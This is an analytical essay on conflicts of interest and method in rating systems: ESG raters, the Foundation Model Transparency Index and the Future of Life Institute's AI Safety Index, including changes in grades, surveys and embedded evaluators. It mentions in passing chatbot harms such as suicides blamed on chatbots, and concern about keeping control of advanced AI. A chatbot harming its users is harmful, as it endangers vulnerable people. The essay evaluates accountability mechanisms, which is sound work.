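*Do Commercial Ties Influence ESG Ratings?* (Li, Lou and Zhang, 2024) examines what happened after Moody's and S&P bought ESG raters in 2019. Many of the companies these raters scored were already paying Moody's or S&P for credit ratings, so a harsh ESG score could upset a valuable client. The sample covered more than 25,000 ESG ratings, according to Singapore Management University's *Uncovering Biases in ESG Ratings*.

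*Do Commercial Ties Influence ESG Ratings?*, the asset manager Mirova's summary of the study, describes the design as a stacked difference-in-differences. The researchers compared how ratings changed for credit-rating clients and for other companies after each purchase, then combined the two comparisons. They measured each rating against the consensus of Refinitiv, MSCI and Sustainalytics. If a rater's scores for its new owner's clients rose by five points relative to that consensus after the purchase, and its scores for other companies rose by two, the estimated effect of being a client would be three points.

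The ESG ratings of the credit-rating agencies' clients rose relative to other companies' ratings. If the clients had really improved, the three other raters should have noticed too. Li and colleagues found that the inflated ratings were worse at predicting later ESG news, so it is unlikely that the agencies, as new owners, were passing on accurate good news about clients they knew well. The inflated ratings also helped clients issue more green bonds, which pay for environmental projects. They helped the agencies keep their credit-rating business as well, so a rater can profit from a generous ESG score without charging for it.

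Tang, Yan and Yao (2025), in *The Determinants of ESG Ratings*, studied raters' owners rather than their clients. They call a company a rater's "sister firm" if the same investment firm holds a large stake in both. They found that sister firms tended to get higher ratings from that rater, especially when the shared owner had a larger stake in the rater.

Investors might prefer to own companies with good ESG records, so the most useful cases are companies that became sister firms because the rater's ownership changed. Their ratings from that rater then rose, while their ratings from other agencies stayed the same. The researchers also found little evidence that the shared owners had pushed the companies to improve, and sister firms with high initial ratings often did worse on ESG later.

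The shared owners may not have asked for favors. *The Determinants of ESG Ratings* attributes part of the effect to owners passing on favorable but unimportant information about the companies. An analyst who honestly gave a company credit for such information could still overrate it. Raters also disagreed more about sister firms than about other companies, so ownership ties may explain a little of the divergence between ESG ratings.

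These two studies found that ratings moved in the direction expected from the incentive and that other raters didn't make the same change, which is stronger evidence than the incentive alone. Because both studies report averages, they can't show that a particular company's rating was biased. They also don't show that hospital badges have the same effect, since a hospital that pays $42,000 for a logo is a much smaller customer than a company that regularly pays to have its bonds rated.

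### What the remedies cost

The easiest remedy is to disclose payments, but patients learn very little from a general statement like US News's. Disclosure can even backfire. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of a jar of coins with advice from others, some of whom earned more when the guess was too high. When these advisers had to disclose this incentive, they gave even higher estimates, and the guessers didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. Naming each paying hospital and the amount would be more useful, mainly because researchers and journalists could then check whether payments and ranks were correlated. However, the rater would have to reveal its prices to competitors and customers.

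Raters can also separate the staff who score from the staff who sell, as the EU now requires of ESG raters that belong to a group with a consulting business. Li and colleagues' results suggest this may not be enough, because a group has an interest in pleasing a client no matter which of its businesses the client pays. Banning the second business would remove that interest, but the rater would lose income and perhaps knowledge of the companies it rates.

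If users pay, the rater has less reason to please the companies it scores. But subscribers can pass the ratings on to others, which is partly why bond raters stopped relying on investors for revenue. A rater that prevents this sharing has to keep its ratings from the public. Users can also prefer inaccurate ratings. MSCI's clients, for example, benefit from grades that rarely change. Few patients would subscribe to hospital ratings, because they seldom need them.

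Donors can keep ratings free for everyone, but they can also stop giving, and a rater that depends on a few of them may avoid findings they would dislike. Member funding works well for IIHS, but few other industries have a group of companies that can afford to pay for ratings and also bears so much of the cost of poor quality.

A rater that needs money from the parties it rates could sell them data instead of badges. Hospitals with bad grades may want data as much as those with good ones, so the rater would have less reason to give out good grades. It would still have reason to pressure hospitals into answering its survey, since more complete data sell better.

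## The Foundation Model Transparency Index for AI developers

A foundation model is an AI model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, that is trained on a broad range of data and can serve as the basis for many products. Since October 2023, a Stanford-led team has scored the developers of these models on how much they tell the public. Its Foundation Model Transparency Index has 100 yes-or-no indicators, and a company gets one point for each it satisfies. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) says the aim is to encourage developers to share more about how they build and release their models.

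The score measures openness, not safety. A developer that tests its model for dangers and publishes alarming results gets the same point as one that publishes reassuring results, and a careful developer that publishes nothing gets no point. Openness and safety can't be separated completely, though, because a company has to carry out a risk evaluation before it can publish the results. The Future of Life Institute grades some of the same companies on safety.

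### How the team scores a company

The indicators fall into three groups. "Upstream" indicators cover what goes into a model, such as training data, human labor and computing power. "Model" indicators cover its properties, abilities and risks, and "downstream" indicators cover how people use it and what rules they must follow. Each indicator counts equally, so a topic's weight depends on how many indicators it has. The 2025 index had 12 on how companies acquire data and three on accountability, such as whether the company discloses a policy to protect whistleblowers.

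For the first edition, the team searched for public information on ten companies. Since then it has asked companies to report on each indicator themselves, partly to avoid missing documents and partly to save work (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*). Two researchers score every answer independently and settle disagreements by discussion. The company then sees its scores and can contest them or disclose more. In 2023 all ten companies responded and eight contested their scores, according to *How Transparent Are Foundation Model Developers?* The team has published the final company reports since 2024, so outsiders can check its decisions more easily than they can check CDP's.

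The team has treated non-response inconsistently. In 2024, 14 of 19 companies agreed to report, and the team left out the other five, including two it had scored the year before, Cohere and Inflection. In 2025, only 7 of 23 agreed. The team then wrote reports on six more companies from public documents because it considered them too significant to omit (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*). Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia also declined and received no score. A company that refuses may therefore get a low score or avoid being ranked.

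### How much of the 2024 rise was real

The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, on the same 100 indicators. Companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators each, which accounts for 14.2 points of the increase. The remaining seven points could come from newer models, a different set of companies, or documents that the team missed in 2023. Missed documents are a plausible cause, because when the team tried an AI agent alongside its own search in 2025, the agent found relevant information that people had overlooked on about 13 indicators per company.

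Some of the new information was substantial. Writer, a startup that sells AI to businesses, revealed that it trained its model on 1,024 Nvidia chips for 74 days. AI21 Labs, an Israeli startup, released the first model card for its model, a standard summary of what a model is and how it performs. But companies disclosed the most about labor, largely because several of them said they had not hired outside workers to produce data. OpenAI's only new disclosure was that it had withdrawn its tool for detecting AI-written text because of inaccuracy.

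The first edition was widely publicized, including in the *New York Times* and Reuters, according to Stanford CRFM, the research center that houses the index. In 2024, however, the eight companies that had also been scored in 2023 averaged only one point more than the six newcomers. If a poor public score had pushed companies to disclose, the returning companies should have led by more. This suggests that the request for a report mattered more than the earlier score, though newcomers may also have been reacting to their competitors' scores, as some companies did when KLD began rating others in their industry. By contrast, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini did find a difference between returning and new companies in face recognition in 2019. Three companies whose systems an earlier audit had criticized had greatly reduced the gaps in accuracy between demographic groups, while two companies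 audited for the first time still had large gaps.

### How much of the 2025 fall was real

In 2025 the average fell by 17 points to 41, but most of this came from a change in the companies. The four that the team scored for the first time (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged less than 22, and two of the top three from 2024 were no longer included. The nine companies scored in both years fell by only six points on average:

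| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Who wrote the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | not scored | 64 | 95 | company |
| Writer | not scored | 56 | 72 | company |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | company |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | index team |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | company |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | company |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | company |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | company |
| Mistral | not scored | 55 | 18 | index team |
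| **Average of the nine** | | **55** | **49** | |

The team also changed most of the questions, keeping only nine indicators the same, adapting 36 and writing 55 new ones. Many became stricter. A company could once earn a point by describing its model's capabilities as vaguely as "text generation," but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. A few became easier, such as those that now require companies to disclose only their five largest sources of data. The drops of two to nine points at Amazon, Anthropic, Google and AI21 Labs may therefore be due entirely to the new questions.

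Meta's 29-point fall and Mistral's 37-point fall are harder to explain this way, since IBM and Writer rose under the same rules. But Mistral's two scores are not very comparable. In 2024, Mistral wrote its own report about a model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone could download. In 2025, the index team wrote the report, and the model was closed.

### What companies stopped disclosing

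The best evidence that some of the decline is real comes from cases where a company disclosed something about its 2024 model but not about its 2025 one. Wan and colleagues give several examples:

| Company | Disclosed in 2024 | Disclosed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | amount of training data (1.2 trillion tokens, or word fragments) | nothing |
| AI21 Labs | computing power, energy and carbon emissions of training | no figures |
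| Meta | number and type of chips used (16,000 Nvidia A100s) | type and total hours of use, but not the number |
| Meta | kinds of behavior that it restricts or prohibits in its model | nothing similar |
| OpenAI | supplier of its computing power (Microsoft Azure) | nothing |
| OpenAI | how it detects misuse and bans users | much less detail |

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) adds that Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 model. Google was so late with the documents for Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments. AI21 Labs still had the third-highest score in 2025, so a high total can hide the fact that a developer has stopped disclosing particular information.

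Eight of the 13 companies now describe how they protect their models from theft, and some did so for the first time because of the index.

### Why the largest developers are in the middle

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all belong to an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, scored between 31 and 46 in 2025. Wan and colleagues suggest that major companies want to avoid a particularly low rank but have little reason to be highly transparent.

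The scores fit this reading fairly well. The five companies ranked fourth through seventh and ninth out of 13. Their scores have also moved closer together since 2023, when they ranged from 12 to 54. Amazon has climbed from the bottom, and Meta has fallen from the top. However, Microsoft also belongs to the forum, and it avoided a low rank by declining to take part. xAI builds some of the most advanced models and tied for last place with 14 points, so not every prominent developer minds being at the bottom.

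Demand from business customers is another possible explanation. A company that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it may want to know about the training data and safety tests. The four developers that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, compared with 30 for those that serve both businesses and consumers and 23 for the two that serve mainly consumers. In 2024 some developers told the team that they were taking part because customers had asked about transparency. But Amazon, one of the four, scored only 39, and one company declined to take part in 2025, saying that this kind of transparency was not appropriate for companies that sell to businesses.

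Lawsuits give developers a reason to say little about their training data. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case, and a detailed list of sources could help other authors sue. Companies scored an average of only 15% on the indicators about the properties of this data. Even Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which let anyone download their models, scored just 20%.

The reason companies give most openly for withholding information is competition. Anthropic called the information proprietary on 27 of the 100 indicators. Google argued that figures on computing power, combined with other details, could help competitors work out its methods. IBM and Writer disclosed everything the team asked about computing power, but they may have had less to protect. IBM estimated the total cost of its model at $10 million, and Writer estimated $7 million to $8 million. The models thought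 to have used the most computing power came from the most secretive developers.

Lawsuits and competition are a better explanation than indifference to the ranking for why the big developers are not at the top, because they also explain which questions the companies leave unanswered. The five forum members scored lower than the other companies on upstream indicators and slightly higher on downstream ones. The higher downstream scores need not come from a fear of ranking last, since a company with many users needs terms of use and rules against misuse anyway, and a large company can afford staff to write them.

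### What effort adds to a score

Companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 averaged 54 points, and those whose reports the index team wrote averaged 25. Some of the gap reflects companies choosing to reveal information that outsiders couldn't find, such as how their teams are organized. More transparent companies may also be more willing to write a report.

Wan and colleagues tested whether companies scored higher because they wrote their own reports. They compared scores on six indicators that depend on something already public, such as downloadable weights or published terms of use, where writing a report should not help. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 of the six points, and the others averaged 3.5. That gap is 18 percentage points, compared with 29 on the whole index. Six indicators are a small sample, but the result suggests that much of the overall gap would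 have existed whoever wrote the reports.

Companies also benefited from arguing with the team. Scores rose by an average of 9.7 points after companies responded to their first results, and AI21 Labs gained 19. IBM seems to have written its answers with the scoring in mind, since it copied the format of the team's sample answers for almost every indicator. But its answers contained real information, and it was the only company to give outsiders such as auditors access to its training data.

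### Critics and lawmakers

*How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (Lambert, Gyges and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed criticism of the index's first edition. It was published eight days after the *New York Times* reported on that edition, and it also appeared on the blog of EleutherAI, an open-source research group. Lambert and colleagues argued that the index measured how well a company documented a commercial product. GPT-4 earned half the points for methods and basic facts about the model, although in their view OpenAI had disclosed nothing significant about how it made GPT-4. They considered releasing a model's weights and data the core of transparency, but doing so earned only about three points that were unavailable to a closed model.

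The critics also found that the team had wrongly marked down BLOOMZ, an openly released research model, for not disclosing information that was in its published paper or linked from its documentation. The critics rescored it at 85, up from 53. Some of them had worked on BLOOMZ or belonged to institutions that had, so they were not neutral, but anyone could check whether the paper contained the supposedly missing information.

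The index's authors replied in correspondence that releasing weights helped a developer earn points on six indicators. The critics answered that GPT-4, whose weights are secret, had earned five of those six. The authors had acknowledged in their paper that companies could game a transparency score or use it to distract from more serious questions. Lambert and colleagues complained that the authors had listed these dangers without designing the index to avoid them.

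Later editions addressed some of the complaints. Companies can now point the team to documents it might miss. A developer that rents computing power can earn the energy point by stating that it lacks the figure and naming the supplier that has it. The team now counts an evaluation as reproducible only if the code and prompts are published. It also scores only companies, not academic or nonprofit projects. Nathan Lambert himself reviewed the 2025 indicators. But open weights still earn only one point directly.

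The critics also predicted that the index would favor big companies, which can hire people to write documents. So far this has not happened, since two startups, Writer and AI21 Labs, came second and third in 2025, while Meta and Google scored less than half as high as IBM. The Stanford centers behind the index have partnerships with IBM and Google. The team says the partnerships did not affect the scores, and the published reports make favoritism easier to detect.

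According to Wan and colleagues, the index's first edition also contributed to the transparency requirements of the European Union's AI Act and to a bill in the US Congress, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act. California has separately passed a law on transparency about the risks of the most advanced models, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) examines the state's choices in implementing it.

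The EU law requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, with penalties from August 2026, though most other disclosures go only to regulators or business customers. Rishi Bommasani, who leads the index, helped write the EU's code of practice for developers. The team also matched its 2025 data indicators to the EU's template for training data summaries, so if companies score better on training data in future, they may be obeying the law rather than responding to the rating.

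## The AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute

The AI Safety Index tries to grade companies' safety practices, whereas the Foundation Model Transparency Index scores their openness. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, publishes the index. It has graded AI companies from A to F four times since December 2024, and no company has scored above a C+. The summary of the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives the aim as "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards," the same kind of pressure that seemed to work on hospital managers in Wisconsin.

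### How the institute arrives at a grade

The July 2026 edition covers nine companies. The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators until June 3, using public documents, news reports and a 35-question survey about things companies seldom publish, such as how they treat whistleblowers and who tests their models before release. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai answered the survey, but Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral did not.

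The Future of Life Institute sorts the indicators into six domains:

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ |
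| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | F | C− | D− | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D− | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D− | F | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D− |

Risk assessment covers tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. A safety framework is a company's published plan for what it will do if a model becomes that dangerous. Existential safety concerns how a company would keep control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

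Seven outside researchers and advocates read the evidence and grade the domains they know best. They have a written scale for each domain, but they decide for themselves how much each indicator counts. The institute averages their grades within each domain, then averages the six domain grades.

Meta's governance grade shows why the weights matter. Its whistleblowing policy scored 4.7 out of 10 for quality, close to the leader's 5.7. But Meta has enforced a non-disparagement agreement against a former director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, who faces a $50,000 fine for each breach. A reviewer who cared most about the written policy might give a C (2.0 points), and one who cared most about the company's conduct might give a D− (0.7). The average would be 1.35, a D+, which neither reviewer gave.

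The institute rounds averages down to the nearest grade. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI's 2.28 is a C. The report's text contradicts the table in places. It gives OpenAI's grade as a C+ and implies that the best grade for existential safety was a C−, when it was a D+. The table is more reliable because it fits the institute's scale.

### How much of the movement is noise

The scores from all four editions come from the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and July 2026 edition.

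| Company | Dec. 2024 | July 2025 | Dec. 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| **Average of these six** | **1.25** | **1.57** | **1.74** | **1.63** |
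| DeepSeek | not graded | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | not graded | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | not graded | 0.33 |

The six companies graded in all four editions improved for a year and then slipped. But the index changed too. The institute used 42 indicators in the first edition, then 33, 35 and 37, and only four reviewers have served on all four panels. If one of seven reviewers grades every company a full grade lower than their predecessor did, each company's score falls by 0.14 points. That is more than any of the top three companies' scores moved between the last two editions. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C on a change of 0.03 points.

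DeepSeek's score nearly tripled in five months and then fell by more than half, although the company had no published safety framework at any point. Reviewers received a guide to Chinese AI law for the December 2025 edition, which may have made them more lenient, but they had the guide in July 2026 as well. When a company publishes very little, its grade depends heavily on how reviewers treat missing evidence, and the institute acknowledges that reviewers differed over this.

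Ranks can mislead as well. One of the headline findings in July 2026 was that Meta had risen from sixth to fourth. Its score improved by 0.22 points, but it would have come fourth even with its old score, because the scores of xAI and Z.ai, which had been just ahead of it, both fell.

### Who answers the survey

The first survey had 85 questions, and only xAI and Zhipu AI answered them in substance. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta pointed the institute to documents they had already published. OpenAI declined to take part. The institute lowered nonrespondents' grades in one domain by one step, such as from a C to a C−. This reduced their overall scores by only about 0.05 points, a far smaller penalty than a hospital could receive under Leapfrog's rule.

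The institute then cut the survey to 34 questions. OpenAI answered in July 2025, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that December, and Meta in 2026. Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who chairs the institute, told Axios for *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at companies, noting that more than half had taken part. He has an interest in believing this, and the share fell in the latest edition, from five of eight to five of nine, because xAI stopped answering and Mistral, which was new to the index, did not answer.

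Still, four large Western developers that gave no substantive answers in 2024 now respond. This is the best evidence that the index influences companies, since no law requires them to fill in the survey. The shorter form probably helped, as the disclosure models predict, and each company that answered made the remaining non-respondents more conspicuous.

Answering the survey can also raise a company's score for reasons that have little to do with the penalty. The institute gives zero for the quality of a whistleblowing policy wherever it has no information. Google DeepMind has no public policy of its own, but it described its rules in the survey and scored 5.6 out of 10, almost as high as Anthropic, which had published its policy.

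### Which improvements the index can claim

Companies have also changed some of the practices the index grades, but most of the changes have at least one other plausible cause.

| Change | Could the index have prompted it? | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy | no, the policy dates from October 2024, before the first edition | a scandal over agreements that stopped former staff from criticizing the company |
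| Meta and xAI published safety frameworks in 2025 | possibly, since both had just received an F in this domain | a pledge at a 2024 summit in Seoul, due in February 2025 |
| xAI published the standing instructions it gives its Grok chatbot | unlikely, since the first edition had no such indicator | two incidents in 2025 in which someone changed the instructions without permission |
| Anthropic published a whistleblowing policy in 2026 | yes, the institute had recommended it | a new California law and OpenAI's example |
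| Leading companies expanded their frameworks in 2026 | possibly | American and European legal deadlines |

The Anthropic case is the strongest. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute advised the company to publish its full policy "to match OpenAI's transparency standard." Anthropic described the policy in its survey answers that autumn and promised to release it. A public version was out by February 2026.

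California's law, SB 53, took effect that January. It protects employees who report catastrophic risks and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. A company that has to write such rules anyway can publish them with little extra work. However, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI received the same advice from the institute and were subject to the same law, and none of them had published a full policy a year later. Whistleblower advocates were also pressing all of these companies, citing the index. Most likely, the recommendation persuaded a company that was already fairly willing.

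Meta and xAI had promised at Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and their grades in that domain rose from F to D+ when they did. Zhipu AI made the same promise and also received an F. The institute told it in 2025 to keep its word, but it still has not published a framework. Zhipu AI faced little other pressure at home, and the low grade and broken promise were evidently not enough to make it act. Mistral, another signatory, has not published a framework either.

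### The pledges that companies weakened

Early frameworks included a promise to stop developing or releasing a model if it became too dangerous for the available safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its binding commitments with recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow if other companies don't. The reviewers say that OpenAI's framework lets the company relax requirements depending on what competitors do, that Google DeepMind has in effect voided its pledge, and that Meta has also backslid.

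The companies understandably worry that a developer that pauses alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. Anthropic and OpenAI have both since said they would support a pause if well-resourced competitors in several countries stop at the same time under terms everyone can verify. The panel answers that if every company waits for the others, none will stop. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board."

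Four companies weakened their pledges, but their grades for safety frameworks barely reflected it. Between December 2025 and July 2026, Anthropic's grade rose from C+ to B−, Meta's rose from D+ to C−, OpenAI's stayed at C+, and only Google DeepMind's fell, from C+ to C. The reviewers gave Anthropic credit for detail, including defined risk levels, an officer responsible for the policy and outside reviews of its risk reports. Those are real improvements, and Anthropic might have earned an even higher grade if it had kept its pledge. But a manager who looked only at the grades would conclude that dropping the pledge carried no penalty.

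This is a serious weakness in an index that works through reputation. The pause pledge was probably the most demanding commitment in the frameworks, and competition created much more pressure to drop it than a few tenths of a point could create to keep it. The index seems more effective at getting companies to document their policies than at getting them to make sacrifices.

### What the grades measure

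The institute cannot check what companies tell it. It assumes that official statements are true, and calls this a significant limitation "given the high stakes involved." It also admits that it often can't distinguish a company that does little from one that discloses little, so the index is partly another measure of transparency. The index leaves out spending on security against model theft because companies rarely reveal it.

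The main exception is the current harms domain, which uses outside researchers' tests of how models behave, along with records of serious incidents. These are closer to outcome measures, but the institute warns that the benchmarks are only a minimum. They miss many of the harms in the news, including suicides that families blame on chatbots. The index also covers too few companies for researchers to test whether better grades predict fewer harms, as they could with crash ratings and drivers' deaths.

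Some indicators measure agreement with the institute. One is whether a company answered the institute's survey. Another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence (AI far beyond human abilities) until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. The statement is one of the institute's own projects. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the institute's press release for the December 2025 edition, mentioned that the chief executive of Z.ai had signed it. Another indicator grades companies on how they engage with AI regulation, and in February 2026 the institute launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for such regulation.

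The direct effect on the grades is probably small. Those three indicators are among ten in one of six domains. With equal weights, they would make up 5% of the overall score, and the best and worst possible results on them would change that score by only about 0.2 points. Z.ai is the only company whose chief executive signed the statement, and it still got a D in that domain. But because reviewers set their own weights, nobody outside the panel can check how much these indicators counted.

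The reviewers' general outlook could matter more. Axios notes that several of them share the institute's deep concern about advanced AI. One of them, David Krueger, founded an advocacy group, and the Future of Life Institute quotes him calling companies' lack of progress on safety plans "scandalous." A pessimistic panel would give every company low grades but might not change their order. The order could change if the panel favors companies whose leaders express similar concern. One indicator rewards leaders for publicly acknowledging catastrophic risks, and reviewers criticized Mistral for downplaying them.

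Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes open models, which anyone can download and adapt. In its view, customers should build in the safety controls they need, and letting a few companies make these decisions in private is itself a risk. This is a real disagreement about what safety requires. A developer can't easily stop people from removing the safeguards in a downloaded model, so an indicator on that subject will always count against open models. But openness doesn't explain why Mistral never published the safety framework it promised at Seoul.

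The institute has three main defenses. The first is that outsiders assign the grades. Most are university professors. They volunteered for the July 2026 edition, and the institute says it chose them partly because they had no conflicts of interest. This protects against financial bias better than against a shared point of view, because the institute picks the panelists and prepares the evidence they read.

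The second defense is that the evidence is public. The report includes the grading sheets, with links to sources, and the companies' survey answers. Anyone can look for errors, as Thaddeus did at Columbia, and a company can show that the institute missed a document. However, the institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether all seven reviewers gave a C or some gave a B and others a D.

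Third, reviewers grade companies against fixed descriptions rather than against each other. Every company could in principle earn an A, and a company's grade shouldn't fall just because its competitors improve, whereas a Leapfrog or MSCI grade can. The descriptions still leave a lot to reviewers' judgment. For instance, a B in governance allows "minor gaps in enforcement or transparency," and reviewers may disagree about what is minor.

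### Do other scorecards agree?

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates only companies' safety frameworks. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) describes how SaferAI scored companies on 65 criteria, from 0% for something a framework didn't mention to 100% for an exemplary measure. SaferAI's July 2025 ratings put Anthropic first with 35%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, Meta with 22%, Google DeepMind with 20% and xAI with 18%. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had scored higher in October 2024.

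On the same day, the AI Safety Index also ranked Anthropic and OpenAI above the other companies on frameworks. Its agreement with SaferAI's ratings proves very little, because the institute had used SaferAI's assessment as its evidence for the domain, so any mistakes in SaferAI's research would affect both. In 2026 the institute's own reviewers did all the scoring, but they still used SaferAI's indicators and underlying evidence.

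AI Lab Watch, a website by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, evaluated what leading AI companies were doing to avert catastrophic risks. He also ran a companion site that examined companies' claims about the safety of their models. He last updated both in September 2025, perhaps because tracking several fast-moving companies is a lot of work for one person. The institute still uses AI Lab Watch's list of companies' safety research and adds newer papers itself, so the two scorecards aren't independent.

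An absolute grade depends heavily on the scorer's standards, as an earlier scorecard shows. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research center at the University of Cambridge, gave Google DeepMind 75% for its safety policies and Meta 48%. Google DeepMind lost points mainly because it had not yet published a policy for scaling up its models responsibly. After the company published one, SaferAI gave it 20%. The two scorecards examined different things, but a reader who saw only the percentages would think the company had become much worse.

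The Foundation Model Transparency Index offers a more independent comparison. The safety index used it as an indicator in 2024 but no longer lists it as one. Eight companies appear in both the July 2026 safety index and the 2025 transparency index:

| Company | Safety rank | Transparency rank | Difference, squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Google | 3 | 2 | 1 |
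| Meta | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| xAI | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 7 | 4 | 9 |
| Mistral | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| **Total** | | | **18** |

For eight companies the rank correlation is

1 − 6 × 18 / (8 × 63) = 0.79

The two lists agree strongly, mostly because both put Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the first three places. When the other five companies are ranked on their own, the correlation falls to 0.2. Readers can have some confidence that the top three differ from the other five, but very little in the order of those five.

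The two lists may agree at the top because the three leaders are safer, or just because they publish more, which would raise their rank on both. The comparison also leaves out IBM, which led the transparency index by a wide margin but isn't graded by the institute.

### First place, and "not a safe AI company"

Anthropic has come first in all four editions. On November 18, 2026, a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company." The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signers included Tegmark, whose institute had given the company its top rank four months earlier.

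The two judgments are compatible because the rank compares Anthropic with eight other companies, while the statement compares it with what the signers think safety requires. Anthropic's grades, a C+ overall and a D+ for existential safety, were already close to the statement's judgment. But "ranked first for safety" is easier to remember and advertise than "C+." Hospitals similarly put their rank on a billboard and leave out the score.

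The statement accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Its organizers also cite the company's decision to drop its unilateral pause commitments, which the institute's reviewers had condemned without lowering the grade. A statement can focus on one decision, whereas in a composite score a company can offset that decision with good marks elsewhere. But the statement names only Anthropic, so it doesn't show readers that the other companies are no better, according to the institute's evidence.

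### Assessors on the inside

In late 2026 two companies began to let outsiders see far more than any scorecard can show. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compares them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. The company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) named four such assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

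In July the institute's reviewers had complained that almost no company obtained an independent review of its safety tests. They also noted that outside testing of OpenAI's model finished only after the company's staff had been using it widely. Embedded assessors could address both problems. The index may have added to the pressure for them, but Illinois has also passed a law requiring independent audits, so the companies had other reasons to prepare.

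An assessor working inside a company can check whether it follows its own framework, while the institute has to rely on what the company says. But the company decides whom to admit, what they may examine and, within limits, what they may publish. A company that expects a bad report can refuse access, just as a manufacturer that expects to fail can decline to apply for certification. The institute can grade companies without their cooperation, and xAI and Mistral still received an F after ignoring its survey.
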